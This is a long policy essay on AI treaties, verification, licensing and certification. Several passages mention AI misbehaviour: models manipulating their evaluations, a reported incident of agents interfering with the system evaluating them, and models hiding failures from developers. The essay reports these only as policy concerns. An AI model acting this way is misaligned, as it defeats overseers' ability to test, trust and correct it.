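*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) calculates how quickly inspectors would need to find a secret project. In its model, discoveries arrive at random, and the country that is behind starts with a 12-month window. To deter that country, inspectors must average about one discovery every 31 months. At that rate, a secret project would still succeed about 68 percent of the time, but the gamble would be worth no more than continued cooperation.

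The required rate of discovery rises as the window shrinks. With three months instead of twelve, inspectors would need to be four times as fast. Governments that wanted safety as well as deterrence would also need faster inspections. By the formula in *Agreements Have a Clock*, cutting the success rate of secret projects to 10 percent over 12 months takes about six times the original rate. But governments may refuse to join an agreement with such intensive inspections, so the paper finds that faster detection is not always worthwhile, even when it helps.

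Chips that report their own use could speed up the detection of violations. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) argues that stability depends most on how much of a lead the first country to defect would gain. If others learned of a violation almost at once, the defector might have only hours to do something decisive, which would make a sudden breakout very unattractive. Nobody has yet built such a system at the necessary scale.

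### When is restraint rational?

The danger of the technology can deter some violations that penalties cannot. Martin and Kelly (2026) argue in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)* that mutual restraint on frontier AI is the rational choice for each state. Whether restraint is rational depends on what each government believes about the risk.

For example, suppose the prize is still 1,000, but the secret project might instead produce a system that nobody can control, in which case the country that built it would lose 10,000. If the government thinks the chance of this is 2 percent, it expects to gain 780 by cheating. At 10 percent, it expects to lose 100. The break-even point is about 9 percent, and above that the government would rather not cheat even if nobody could catch it.

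A government worried about the dangers of frontier AI may still race if it expects its rival to. Like a company willing to slow down if others do, it mostly needs reassurance that its rival is complying, which inspections can provide. A less worried government would like everyone else to stop while it continues, so it must also face a threat of punishment.

*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* notes that a government may prefer a race to a mutual pause if it thinks the benefit of winning exceeds the harm of losing and considers catastrophe very unlikely. If both sides feel this way, the game is called Deadlock, and no penalty can rescue an agreement because neither side wants one.

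*The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, argues that a moratorium can serve a state's own interest under certain conditions, but leaves open whether those conditions hold today. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) also argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium. Lawfare adds that a truce makes more sense the closer two rivals are in a race for a powerful military technology, because a country far ahead has a better chance of winning and so has more to give up.

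These analyses disagree less than their titles suggest. They reach different conclusions because they assign different values to winning, losing and catastrophe. President Trump dismisses the idea that AI threatens humanity, so his ranking of these outcomes may be closer to Deadlock than to the one Martin and Kelly's argument requires, though a serious accident could quickly change it.

### Do treaties fail when it matters?

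McBride and Thierer (2025) say in *The Trouble With AI Safety Treaties* that the history of arms control should make Americans wary. They write that nations "cheat" when their security or prosperity is threatened. Three cases partly support this claim.

**North Korea** joined the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985 and admitted inspectors in 1992. Within months they found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium. The IAEA demanded a special inspection, based partly on other countries' intelligence, and North Korea refused. It left the IAEA in 1994 but remained in the treaty. A deal with the United States that year froze its plutonium production for eight years. The deal collapsed in 2002 after the United States accused North Korea of secretly enriching uranium. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the treaty in January 2003 and tested a bomb in October 2006.

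The treaty failed to stop a determined government. Its defenders reply that 21 years passed between joining and testing, and that the inspectors did their job. Poverty and technical difficulty must have caused some of that delay, so the treaty can't account for all of it. The treaty probably had more effect on other countries. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 states might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, and today nine do.

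The nuclear record is mixed news for AI. Inspectors detected North Korea's cheating more than a decade before its first nuclear test, but governments still did not prevent the test. Under an AI treaty, they might have only months to respond to a violation.

The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1975, and broke it from the beginning. Its secret weapons program employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials accused the Soviet Union of violating the treaty, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A senior scientist defected in 1989 and described the program, and President Yeltsin acknowledged it in 1992.

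Critics say the Soviet Union's secret violation of the Biological Weapons Convention shows that authoritarian states sign treaties they intend to break. It is certainly the worst precedent for anyone who hopes intelligence agencies would notice a large secret AI project. Supporters of arms control point out that the convention had no inspectors. A member could take a complaint to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The cheating did not shift the balance of power, but I take no comfort from that, because a nuclear superpower had little use for anthrax, whereas an AI lead might be decisive.

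**The Chemical Weapons Convention**, in force since 1997, has inspectors, who by July 2023 had verified the destruction of every declared stockpile, more than 72,000 tonnes in total. They have been much less successful with weapons that governments did not declare.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus and an American threat of airstrikes, and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. The convention's investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in 2017. Members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a mild punishment for using nerve gas. In 2018, the United Kingdom blamed Russia for a nerve agent attack in Salisbury, about five months after Russia had supposedly destroyed its last chemical weapons. Western governments expelled more than 100 Russian diplomats, but no member requested a challenge inspection,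 then or at any other time in the convention's first 25 years.

That last fact matters for AI because MIRI's draft also relies on challenge inspections. Requesting one is a public accusation, and the government that requests it looks foolish if inspectors find nothing. An AI treaty could make short-notice visits routine by setting a fixed number each year, so that a visit implied no accusation. The draft's limit of 20 challenge inspections a year in each country could serve as that number.

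The record of past treaties suggests that inspectors can confirm what a government has declared and sometimes expose a lie, but that punishment depends on powerful states, which have rarely been willing to act against one another.

### What if a government cannot control its own companies?

An agreement between states depends on each government's ability to make its companies obey, and a government may fail at this even if its leaders are sincere. *A Narrow Path*, for instance, calls for national regulators with adequate independence from politics, which China's political system does not offer.

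During China's campaign against air pollution between 2013 and 2017, some officials in the provinces of Hebei and Shandong under-reported emissions, switched off monitors and delayed enforcement because they depended on heavy industry for growth. If an AI laboratory brought a province jobs and prestige, officials might similarly help it submit misleading safety reports. China could then violate a treaty without its central government deciding to, and the United States would have trouble telling this from deliberate cheating.

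Pollution enforcement in China improved after the central government sent its own inspection teams, bypassing local officials. Beijing can also act abruptly, as in 2020, when regulators halted the stock market launch of the financial company Ant Group days before trading. China's nuclear power regulators have little political independence, but they work with IAEA inspectors and have a generally good record. A treaty should therefore probably require China to have competent central inspectors and give foreign inspectors access, without requiring an independent agency.

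None of this helps if a country's leaders want to cheat. Enforcement could fail in the United States as well as in China. An American president could tell the Commerce Department to go easy on a favored company, or a court could strike down the law that carries out the treaty. Koopmanschap and Barten leave open how the two countries would check each other's domestic enforcement. Each could observe the other's inspections, so that a missed violation would embarrass both.

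### Do agreements restrain only the law-abiding?

McBride and Thierer's further claim that AI safety agreements "will never bind illiberal nations" goes too far. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed more than 1,800 missiles, over twice as many as the United States, while American inspectors watched. The Soviet Union was just as illiberal in this case as in the anthrax case, but the missile treaty had inspectors and gave the Soviets something they wanted in return. The United States withdrew in 2019, saying Russia had broken the treaty, but by then the treaty had kept a whole class of missiles out of Europe for most of three decades.

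A better version of the objection is that violations are easier to detect in an open society. American engineers talk to reporters and sue their employers, while Chinese engineers who did so would take a much greater risk. Suppose the chance of detecting a violation is 50 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China. With the original gain of 10 and penalty of 30, the same rules would deter cheating by the United States but not by China.

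Negotiators could respond by putting more inspectors in China, which Beijing would resent, or by raising the penalty. At a 15 percent chance of detection, the penalty would have to be about 57 instead of 30. They could also rely more on chip tracking and power records, which depend less on people speaking freely. If none of this were possible, the United States would be right to refuse limits that would seriously harm it if China cheated.

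### Agreeing in advance when to brake

Shlomit Wagman used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, which sets international standards in that field. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that the U.S. and China will not agree on privacy, censorship or military AI. She thinks they could still agree to prevent a few catastrophes that neither wants, such as losing control of a system that copies itself or improves its own successors.

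Under her pact, the two governments would decide in advance which warning signs matter and which kinds of development must slow or pause, but only when those signs appear. The signs might include a rapid rise in the share of AI research that AI does by itself, more sophisticated attempts by models to manipulate their tests, or an unusual jump in computing power. The restrictions would take effect before a model had the dangerous ability, once it was approaching that ability too quickly for safeguards to keep up.

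Wagman admits that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable and its consequences serious enough that obeying is the better strategy. In this sense the pact can work without trust, though it still needs inspectors as much as any other agreement does.

Settling the triggers beforehand lets a slowdown start without anyone having to make an accusation. A president who slows American companies can point to a rule that applies to China too. It is also easier to accept a limit on a future model than to give up one that already exists.

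Most of her signs are hard to apply because they are matters of judgment. Inspectors can count chips, but they may argue for months about whether a model tried to manipulate a test or just made a mistake. The government whose company is ahead will have a strong incentive to prolong the argument. A workable version would probably need numerical criteria wherever possible, a small technical panel to decide the rest within days, and a rule that development stays slowed during any dispute.

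Some of the signs may have appeared already. AI does a growing share of AI research, and Wagman cites the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents tried to interfere with the system evaluating them. If the two governments adopted her list of signs today, they would have to either slow down immediately or set the triggers above the present level.

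## Do the two approaches compete, or does each need the other?

Every agreement described so far relies on national governments to restrain companies. National licensing can begin without an agreement, but fear of foreign rivals limits how strict it can become. This suggests that the two approaches should support each other. But the machine learning researcher David Krueger sees a conflict, because he thinks any system that lets AI development continue will be harder to enforce than one that ends it.

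### Krueger's case for stopping

Krueger wants something more drastic than MIRI's draft treaty, which would let countries keep their chips. In *Systematically dismantle the AI compute supply chain*, written in April 2026, he proposes an international commitment to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Governments would compensate the companies and buy back undeclared chips, perhaps at well above the market price. They might also have to monitor former industry workers. He thinks consumers would lose little except AI.

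*Stopping AI is easier than Regulating it* argues that stopping AI would be an easier way to reduce the risk to an acceptable level than an agreement that lets the United States and China continue in authorized directions. Under such an agreement, inspectors would have to know what chips were doing as well as where they were. Negotiators could allow existing models to run and forbid further training, but people could still use a permitted model to advance AI, for example by having it automate research. Banning certain requests might not help, because someone designing a better training method could ask the model to solve an equation, then speed up some code, then summarize some test results, and no single request would look forbidden.

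If the two governments wanted to permit new systems later, they would also have to keep agreeing on what is safe. Krueger points out that no set of tests can show that an AI system won't go rogue, and that developers can build a model to fool a particular test. Each government would therefore prefer tests that favored its own models. The governments could require models to pass both sides' tests, but Krueger suspects that fooling an unfamiliar test is easier than writing one that nobody can fool.

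His last argument concerns breakout time. A country with many licensed data centers could leave the agreement and immediately use them for anything it liked. Training a more powerful model might take months, but modifying an existing one might take days. If the country first had to rebuild the chip industry, its rivals would probably have years to negotiate.

Krueger concludes that only three positions make sense: no international regulation can appreciably slow AI in the areas that matter, stopping AI would work but so would milder measures, or only stopping would work. He would bet on the third. He rejects the common view that stopping is too hard and governments should therefore regulate AI in some other way.

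Much of Krueger's argument fits the evidence on verification, but the advantage in breakout time is probably smaller than he suggests. Roughly a million AI chips may be impossible to trace to an owner. A country that had hidden 10,000 of them could complete a 10²⁶ FLOP training run in about ten months without rebuilding anything. As Krueger notes, hidden chips are a problem under licensing too, so this does not reverse his comparison. But dismantling the industry would lengthen breakout time by years only if the search for existing chips went very well.

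Dismantling would still involve some separating of permitted from forbidden activities. One reader asked Krueger whether he would close TSMC completely, since he seemed to expect phones and laptops to stay in production. TSMC makes processors for those as well as for AI. Unless governments closed TSMC's advanced factories altogether, inspectors would have to stay and check which chips the factories made. That is still much easier than checking what millions of chips are computing.

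### Counting the politics

Krueger sets political difficulty aside because he wants to establish what should happen before asking how to achieve it. This is a sensible way to choose a goal, but a policy that no government will adopt isn't easy in the usual sense.

A policy's chance of success is the chance that governments adopt it multiplied by the chance that it works once adopted. Suppose dismantling would work 90 percent of the time and a regulated agreement only 30 percent, but governments have a 2 percent chance of adopting the first and a 15 percent chance of adopting the second. Dismantling then has a 1.8 percent chance of success, and the regulated agreement has a 4.5 percent chance. If the regulated agreement would work only 3 percent of the time, its chance of success falls to 0.45 percent, which is lower than dismantling's.

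These numbers are invented, but they show that once politics counts, Krueger's conclusion holds only if the alternatives are almost worthless or if dismantling is not much harder to get adopted. At present, dismantling does look much harder to get adopted. Krueger calls the United States the main sticking point, because it is far ahead and racing hard. Garrison Lovely, in a book excerpt that AI Frontiers published in October 2026, argues that stopping the race is entirely possible but that business interests stand in the way. Dismantling would hurt those interests far more than a license would.

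Krueger's one good reply is that a more enforceable pause should also be easier to sell, since opponents often say a pause is politically impossible because nobody could enforce it. Enforceability would help persuade a government whose main worry is Chinese cheating. It would do less to persuade the Trump administration, which also wants to keep the American lead, because a perfectly enforced pause would take that lead away.

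A commenter on an earlier version of *Stopping AI is easier than regulating it* pointed out that Krueger counts a country's incentive to break an agreement as a difficulty for regulation, but treats its incentive not to sign one as mere politics. Krueger answered that he imagines a magic wand that can make governments adopt a policy but can't control how anyone behaves afterwards. He admitted that he had not fully worked this out, and accepted that incentives against signing might have to count too. That is a large concession, because those incentives are the main obstacle to his proposal.

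The same commenter objected that a policy can be harder to enforce and still be better overall. A ban on cars would be easier to enforce than speed limits, since any moving car would break the law, but few people would prefer it. Krueger answers that the benefits of AI don't matter if the rules protecting them don't work. Who is right depends on how much harm a failure would do. If a catastrophe would do 100 times as much harm as continued development would do good, regulation is the better choice as long as it adds less than about one percentage point to the chance of catastrophe. Society can tolerate daily speeding because it doesn't threaten civilization, but someone who thinks one secret AI project could kill everyone will accept almost no violations.

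### Different tools for different risks

The policy researcher David Manheim largely agrees with Krueger but thinks Krueger has started an unnecessary fight. In Manheim's view, treaties, regulation and research do different jobs. Fraud, discrimination and liability belong mostly to national law, and an international body would handle them badly. No single country's regulator can control a race between great powers. Research supplies the measurements and tools, regulation makes companies use them, and treaties give states a reason not to defect.

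Krueger has since clarified that he doesn't oppose other regulation. He expects a stop to help it, because countries could then regulate according to their own values without falling behind. He and Manheim still disagree about the order. Krueger thinks a stop probably has to come before any regulation that slows AI much, while Manheim's division of labor allows all three to proceed together.

Manheim's division fits frontier models less neatly than it fits fraud. A license can keep a dangerous American model away from criminals whether or not China has a similar rule. Without an international agreement, though, it can't reassure the American government that China isn't about to build something more powerful.

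Ron Bodkin, who wants mandatory safety cases, disagrees with Krueger more strongly. In a reply to Krueger's essay, he argues that safety standards can be achieved in time and that support for a hard pause is far from mature enough. He would start with a state such as California, demand stronger safety cases as models became more dangerous, and extend the system to other countries. Regulators would first block unsafe releases and eventually unsafe training. He also expects that a pause would push development toward secret projects and rogue actors, while licensed companies would work where regulators could see them.

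Bodkin accepts that nobody yet knows how to show with high confidence that a very capable system is safe. He sees this as a reason to demand the evidence, since companies would then have to pay for the missing science, and he asks what would happen if half of a laboratory's resources went into its safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett, Koessler and colleagues, 2024) supports part of this, noting that aviation and nuclear power already use safety cases, but it adds that more has to happen before such cases can substantially inform decisions about frontier AI. Until then, a regulator would have to refuse nearly everything or accept weak arguments. If it refused, Bodkin's plan would become a national pause, and all of Krueger's questions about China would apply again.

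California's record is not very encouraging for the plan. In 2024 the state legislature passed S.B. 1047, which would have required risk assessments and safeguards before release, subject to outside auditing. According to an analysis for the California State Assembly, it would also have banned the release of models posing an unreasonable risk of catastrophe and created a Board of Frontier Models. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. Its successor, S.B. 53, takes what another California State Assembly analysis calls a "very light-touch approach." The FRONTIER Act would forbid states to require approval for training or release, which would rule out state licensing.

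Bodkin's best argument is that the United States drives the race and that Chinese progress follows from American investment. If so, strict American rules would slow both countries, and an agreement could come later. Evidence that Chinese companies could catch up within months does not settle this, since catching up with a leader is easier than advancing without one. American regulators would have to slow their own companies before they could find out whether Chinese companies would slow too.

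### How certification would combine the two

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) offers the most developed proposal for combining national licensing with an international agreement. An International AI Organization would set minimum standards and certify countries that adopted them in law and could enforce them. It would not certify companies. Certified countries would refuse to import products containing AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell AI chips to uncertified countries.

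In the version that Trager and colleagues sketch, each country would have to license models above a compute threshold (such as 10²⁴ FLOP), companies that train large models, and data centers above a certain size (such as 1,000 chips). The example threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP is also the level at which MIRI would ban training.

Larkspur, the hypothetical start-up, wants to train a model with 120 times that much compute on 35,000 rented chips. Its application might go like this:

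1. Larkspur applies to an American regulator for a company license and shows that its systems are secure and that it has followed earlier rules.
2. It describes the planned model, including the training method, the data and the hardware. Larkspur or an outside tester assesses the risks.
3. It rents chips from a licensed data center, which may not serve unlicensed companies and must report the training run. The regulator checks that the run took place on the declared hardware.
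4. The regulator approves release on conditions, such as limits on who can modify or copy the model.
5. A Japanese hospital buys access. Because the United States is certified, Japan lets the product in, though it may add requirements of its own.

The international auditors examine the American regulator and never see Larkspur's model. They might ask why the regulator approved the application or whether it has enough qualified staff. This makes the scheme easier for the United States to accept than inspections by a rival, but the Japanese government has to trust a judgment that no foreigner has checked directly.

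Keeping inspectors out does not protect every secret. Suppose an American company finds a way to train models with a tenth of the compute. The organization should then lower its threshold, but American officials would reveal the discovery if they explained why. Trager and colleagues suggest following the IAEA's practice of letting only a few staff members see intelligence from member states. A government could also recommend a new threshold without giving its reasons, although others would have less reason to accept it.

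A smaller hypothetical country, Halmar, has copied the licensing law but employs only four inspectors. Auditors discover that a data center there has been renting its 5,000 chips to an unlicensed company. The organization could offer to monitor Halmar's companies itself, a service that Trager and colleagues propose for countries that cannot afford a capable agency. Halmar would still have to impose the penalties, and it would lose its certificate if it refused to act.

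Chip exports to Halmar would then stop. A German carmaker that had built a Halmar company's translation model into its cars would have to remove the model to keep selling the cars in certified countries. Halmar's businesses would soon press the government to hire inspectors.

The chip ban would be easier to enforce than the import ban. Customs officers can stop a crate of processors, but they can't easily tell which model wrote the software in a car, and anyone can download a model whose weights are public. Trager and colleagues acknowledge that software is harder to control than physical goods. They also argue that such restrictions are compatible with world trade law, which has exceptions for safety and national security, as long as governments do not use them as disguised protectionism.

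### What if the country that fails is the United States?

Halmar could lose its certificate with little effect on the other members, but they would have to give up American AI if the United States lost its own.

*International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (Harack, 2024) distinguishes a basic and a strong version of enforcement. In the basic version, each country decides whether to restrict trade with uncertified countries, while in the strong version it must put the restrictions into law before it can be certified. A common problem with sanctions is that every country would rather let others bear the cost. The strong version solves this by making punishment automatic, so that members would have to act together to prevent it.

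Automatic punishment could also break the system. Suppose the United States left and Japan could not manage without American models. Japan would have to give them up or lose its own certificate, and if it lost the certificate, every other member would have to stop trading with it. Trager and colleagues expect that a key state's departure could set off a cascade that pushes the agreement back to voluntary enforcement, if it survived at all. The scheme therefore has more power over countries that need the market than over those that supply it.

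It would also leave out AI that governments build for military or intelligence purposes. Trager and colleagues excluded these systems in 2023 because private companies did most frontier research and arms control looked slow, and they hoped civilian rules would prepare the way for military ones. But a government could escape the rules by moving a project from a company to its defense ministry. National laws have the same gap. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes that exemptions for defense and national security recur across its sample and that the separate rules for those fields are often unpublished. The exemption is tolerable if the aim is safer commercial products, but it is a serious weakness in any effort to stop a race between governments, since each side would most fear a secret state project.

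None of the leading AI powers would pass certification under the three-license version today, since even China's rules don't cover training for internal use. Trager and colleagues would let countries use other methods that achieve the same results, which might help the EU qualify. Even so, none of the countries that matter most would qualify as members, so the organization would have to begin by building national regulators.

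### How similar systems work

Other industries already divide the work between national and international bodies.

| System | National role | What the international body checks | Consequence of failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed AI certification | License models, companies and data centers | Whether the country has adequate rules and enforces them | Loss of trade in chips and AI products |
| Civil aviation | License airlines, crews and aircraft | Whether the country can oversee safety | Other countries may bar its airlines |
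| Nuclear energy | License reactors | Whether nuclear material stays in peaceful use | Possible referral to the UN Security Council |
| Money-laundering rules | Supervise banks and prosecute offenders | Whether the laws exist and produce results | A place on a public list |

Civil aviation is the closest match. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets minimum standards and audits each country's regulator, but it cannot ground an aircraft. The US Federal Aviation Administration can bar a country's airlines if their regulator falls short of ICAO standards, and China and the EU have related policies. ICAO's most serious finding is a "significant safety concern." According to ICAO's *Safety audit results*, this means the state is not providing enough oversight, and does not necessarily mean that any airline is unsafe. Halmar would also fail for insufficient oversight,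 even if nobody had yet trained a dangerous model there.

The audits can bring improvement. Nigeria raised its overall score from about 70 percent to 91 percent, African Pilot (2026) reported. But the global average was only 67.7 percent at the end of 2024, according to ICAO, and regulators scored worst, at 57 percent, on resolving the safety problems they had found. Aviación al Día reports that the average reached 69.8 percent in 2025 and that inspections and the retention of qualified staff remained among the weaknesses.

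Those scores are tolerable in aviation because a country with a poor regulator mostly endangers people who fly on its airlines, and other countries can ban those airlines. Countries have no similar way to block a computer virus or a pathogen designed with a model from a badly regulated data center. Aviation regulators also learn from crashes, which are visible and usually limited, but an AI regulator may have to prevent a kind of accident that has never happened.

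Trager and colleagues cite a fall in aviation accidents from 41 in 1944, the year governments agreed to create ICAO, to 23 in 2019, despite thousands of times as many passengers. This is an impressive record, but better aircraft must explain much of it. International aviation also had standards for half a century before anyone systematically checked whether countries applied them. ICAO launched its audits in 1999, after states had raised concerns in 1992 that some governments could not oversee safety, according to *ICAO Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme (USOAP)*.

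Nuclear regulation separates safety from security more sharply. A national regulator decides whether a reactor is safe enough to operate. IAEA inspectors check that nobody has diverted its fuel to make weapons. A similar division could work for AI, with national regulators judging safety cases and international inspectors accounting for chips and large training runs. The international body would not have to decide whether a model was safe, a judgment that Krueger thinks would wreck an agreement.

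Belfield prefers the nuclear model partly because the IAEA examines individual facilities and can back its findings with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, while ICAO examines governments. He regards the difference as one of degree. He also points out that the IAEA's first safeguards covered only research reactors and small power reactors, and that its safeguards later grew much more intrusive. By his count, 178 of the 193 UN members now belong to the agency.

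The comparison fails because inspections under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, as Trager and colleagues note, verify the claims only of countries without nuclear weapons. An AI agreement would have to restrain the United States and China, the nearest equivalents to the nuclear powers. Referral to the Security Council would be little use against either, since both have a veto. Nuclear material is also easier to account for because, unlike an AI model, it can't be copied and sent abroad over the internet.

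The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) shows how far governments can get against money laundering without a treaty. Its members send experts to assess one another's laws and how well they work. Countries with serious weaknesses go on a "grey list" while they work through an agreed plan, and the worst go on a blacklist. Foreign banks then become more cautious about doing business in the listed countries. FATF's network covers more than 200 jurisdictions, according to FATF (2026). In June 2026, 22 of them were on the grey list, and North Korea, Iran and Myanmar were on the blacklist, as Sanction Scanner's *FATF Plenary June 2026* (2026) reported.

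The pressure often works, at least in getting countries to comply formally. Trager and colleagues report that 76 percent of countries complied with FATF's 40 recommendations in 2022, up from 36 percent in 2012, but add that it is hard to measure how much money laundering has fallen. FATF has tried to address this problem, and says its latest round of assessments puts more emphasis on results (FATF, 2025). An AI certifier would also be tempted to count laws and agencies, because it could not measure the disasters they prevented.

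FATF is also slow. South Africa and Nigeria joined the grey list in February 2023 and left it in October 2025, after completing their plans. If the compute used for frontier training keeps growing fivefold a year, it will grow about 70-fold over a similar period, so an AI certifier would need to suspend chip exports to a country while that country corrected its failings. North Korea and Iran are both on the blacklist, which suggests that listing has little effect on governments already cut off from the world economy. This may matter less for AI, because those countries cannot make advanced chips, although China increasingly can.

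### Which should governments build first?

Trager and colleagues assume that the leading countries will regulate at home and then harmonize their rules. Belfield describes a similar sequence: national safety institutes test models and compare methods, summits turn the best methods into common standards, an agency monitors compliance, and access to chips depends on that compliance. In practice, the summits drifted toward investment and adoption, and the United States had already restricted chip exports to China. Those restrictions are now in place without a set of safety standards that China could meet to have them lifted.

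Krueger's worry about gradual construction is a serious one. Each year of licensed growth leaves more chips in more places, and he says that dismantling the industry becomes less effective as time passes. Growth also gives companies and investors more to lose from a halt. A government that thinks it may need to stop AI development therefore can't treat licensing as a neutral first step. It would need to record from the start where the chips go, and perhaps limit how many any site may hold.

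But if a treaty came first, countries would almost immediately need laws, officials and a way to hear appeals before they could close chip factories or inspect private data centers. MIRI's draft gives countries 120 days to register their large clusters, and a country that already licensed data centers would have most of the register on the first day. *Radical Optionality* (Winter and Bullock, 2026) recommends building up government capacity while avoiding overregulation in the short term. Chip registers, secure communications and staff who can judge a safety case fit that advice, and they would be useful under a license, a certification scheme or a halt.

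International talks don't have to wait until national licensing systems are finished. Fifty-two governments negotiated the convention that created ICAO in about a month in 1944, and Trager and colleagues propose settling the structure of an AI organization within six months of a summit, separately from its technical standards. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack say the organization could begin with a few major players. These would probably have to include the United States, because a certificate is worth little if it doesn't give access to American chips and models.

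Countries most need to act together on rules that would put them at a disadvantage in a race, such as a cap on training or a long wait before release. Congress could pass such a rule with a clause delaying it until China adopted an equivalent one, and China could do the same. Neither country would then have to slow down first, and each would have its regulator ready when the other acted. Someone would still have to decide whether the two rules were equivalent and whether both governments were enforcing them, which is the job Trager and colleagues designed their certifier to do.

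## When is it worth campaigning for one or the other?

Someone with a year to spare and a modest budget can't bring about a treaty or a licensing law. They can only make one of them slightly more likely, so the better policy isn't always the better one to campaign for. Advocates often merge four separate questions:

- How likely are governments to adopt the policy?
- How much would a campaign change that?
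- How much would the policy reduce the risk?
- What happens if governments adopt a bad version, or the campaign provokes a backlash?

How much a campaign could change a policy's chance of adoption matters more to a campaigner than the chance itself, though the chance gets the most attention. If Congress is already 90 percent likely to pass a licensing law, one more campaign adds little. A treaty with a 2 percent chance could deserve more effort if a campaign could raise that to 3 percent.

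### An invented example

Suppose two campaigns cost the same. One promotes a treaty that would remove 60 percent of the risk of an AI catastrophe, and adds 0.1 percentage points to the chance that governments adopt it. The other promotes a licensing law that would remove only 5 percent of the risk, because regulators lack good tests and the law doesn't bind foreign developers. But the law is easier to pass, and the campaign adds 1 percentage point to its chances.

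Treaty: 0.1 × 60% = 0.06 points

Licensing: 1 × 5% = 0.05 points

A score of 0.06 means that the campaign removes 0.06 percent of the risk on average. The treaty campaign scores slightly higher, although it is ten times less likely to make the difference. If the licensing law removed 7 percent of the risk instead of 5, its campaign would score 0.07 and come out ahead. Nobody can tell a policy that is 5 percent effective from one that is 7 percent effective, so this arithmetic can't settle the choice, but it does show what a person has to believe to prefer one campaign over the other.

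Side effects can also reverse the ranking. Suppose the treaty campaign adds 0.2 points to the chance of a botched agreement that increases the risk by 10 percent. That reduces the campaign's expected benefit by 0.02 points to 0.04, which is less than the benefit of campaigning for licensing.

The two policies may also affect each other. If a licensing law raised the chance of a treaty by 2 percentage points, the licensing campaign's score would rise by 0.012 points (1% × 2% × 60%) to 0.062, slightly higher than the treaty campaign's. But if politicians decided the law was enough and the treaty's chances fell by 2 points, the licensing campaign's score would drop to 0.038.

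### The beliefs that decide it

The next table changes one assumption at a time. These numbers are invented too.

| Change to the example | Treaty campaign | Licensing campaign |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Two-thirds of the treaty's added chance comes too late to matter | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Careful testing is enough to keep AI aligned, so licensing removes 20 percent of the risk | 0.06 | 0.20 |
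| Regulators can't recognize a safe model, so licensing removes 1 percent | 0.06 | 0.01 |
| China would refuse any treaty | 0 | 0.05 |
| Slowing American companies also slows Chinese ones, so licensing removes 10 percent | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Inspectors miss most secret projects, so the treaty removes 20 percent | 0.02 | 0.05 |

If Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast is right, a treaty campaign has about two years to succeed, whereas the United States and the Soviet Union took six years to negotiate their 1987 missile treaty. In 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now works on AI forecasts, gives a median estimate that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. The Institute for Progress cites a simpler forecast from METR, a testing organization, that AI will do more than 99 percent of this research by 2032.

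Many people don't believe superintelligence is coming any time soon. Mowshowitz reports in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* that this was the loudest objection to Kokotajlo's proposal. People who hold this view have little reason to support a halt, but might still want licensing to prevent misuse.

**Difficulty of alignment.** Kokotajlo thinks researchers could probably solve alignment with enough time, but not in a few months. One reason is that a misaligned model might hide its failures until it was too late to correct them, so developers would lose the feedback engineers normally rely on. People who expect ordinary testing to catch such failures will rate licensing much higher.

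In 2023, supporters and opponents of a pause debated online. *Pause For Thought*, an essay on that debate, quotes David Manheim's conclusion that most of the disagreement came from different predictions, not different values. Evidence could therefore reduce the disagreement by changing those predictions.

In September 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said "we can't pause" because "the Chinese won't pause," according to the Center for American Progress. Kokotajlo agrees that Chinese leaders probably don't want a deal yet. He thinks they don't take loss of control very seriously and believe time is on their side. They might change their minds after more incidents, or if they realized that America's advantage in chips would keep them behind.

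But when asked which country was less likely to end up wanting a deal, he said it was probably the United States, because the country in the lead has more reason to think things are fine. If he is right, an American treaty campaign is at least aimed at the government that needs more persuading. However, a Chinese government that came to see superintelligence as decisive might build faster instead of negotiating.

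AI Frontiers argues that inspectors could start verification soon, since most AI companies already record their employees' screens and keystrokes and log their experiments. Inspectors might need little more than read-only access. Kokotajlo says governments could begin today without new technology, by switching off the chips and sending people to check that they are cold. Switching off the chips would also cut off every customer. He estimates that a crash program would take 6 to 18 months to get new, monitored data centers working.

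Kokotajlo also estimates that about 99 percent of the computing power useful for AI progress is in large data centers that their owners could declare. He considers this good enough because rapid progress on the remaining 1 percent would be very hard. But 1 percent of the world's roughly 20 million AI chips is about 200,000, plenty for a secret project if one government could gather them.

### A halt or a managed slowdown?

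MIRI wants governments to halt the development of more capable AI now, under the treaty that Scher and colleagues drafted. The 2025 Statement on Superintelligence, whose signers include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. A bill that Senator Bernie Sanders unveiled in September 2026 would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence (Barrett, 2026, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*). Like any national rule, it would not bind developers in China.

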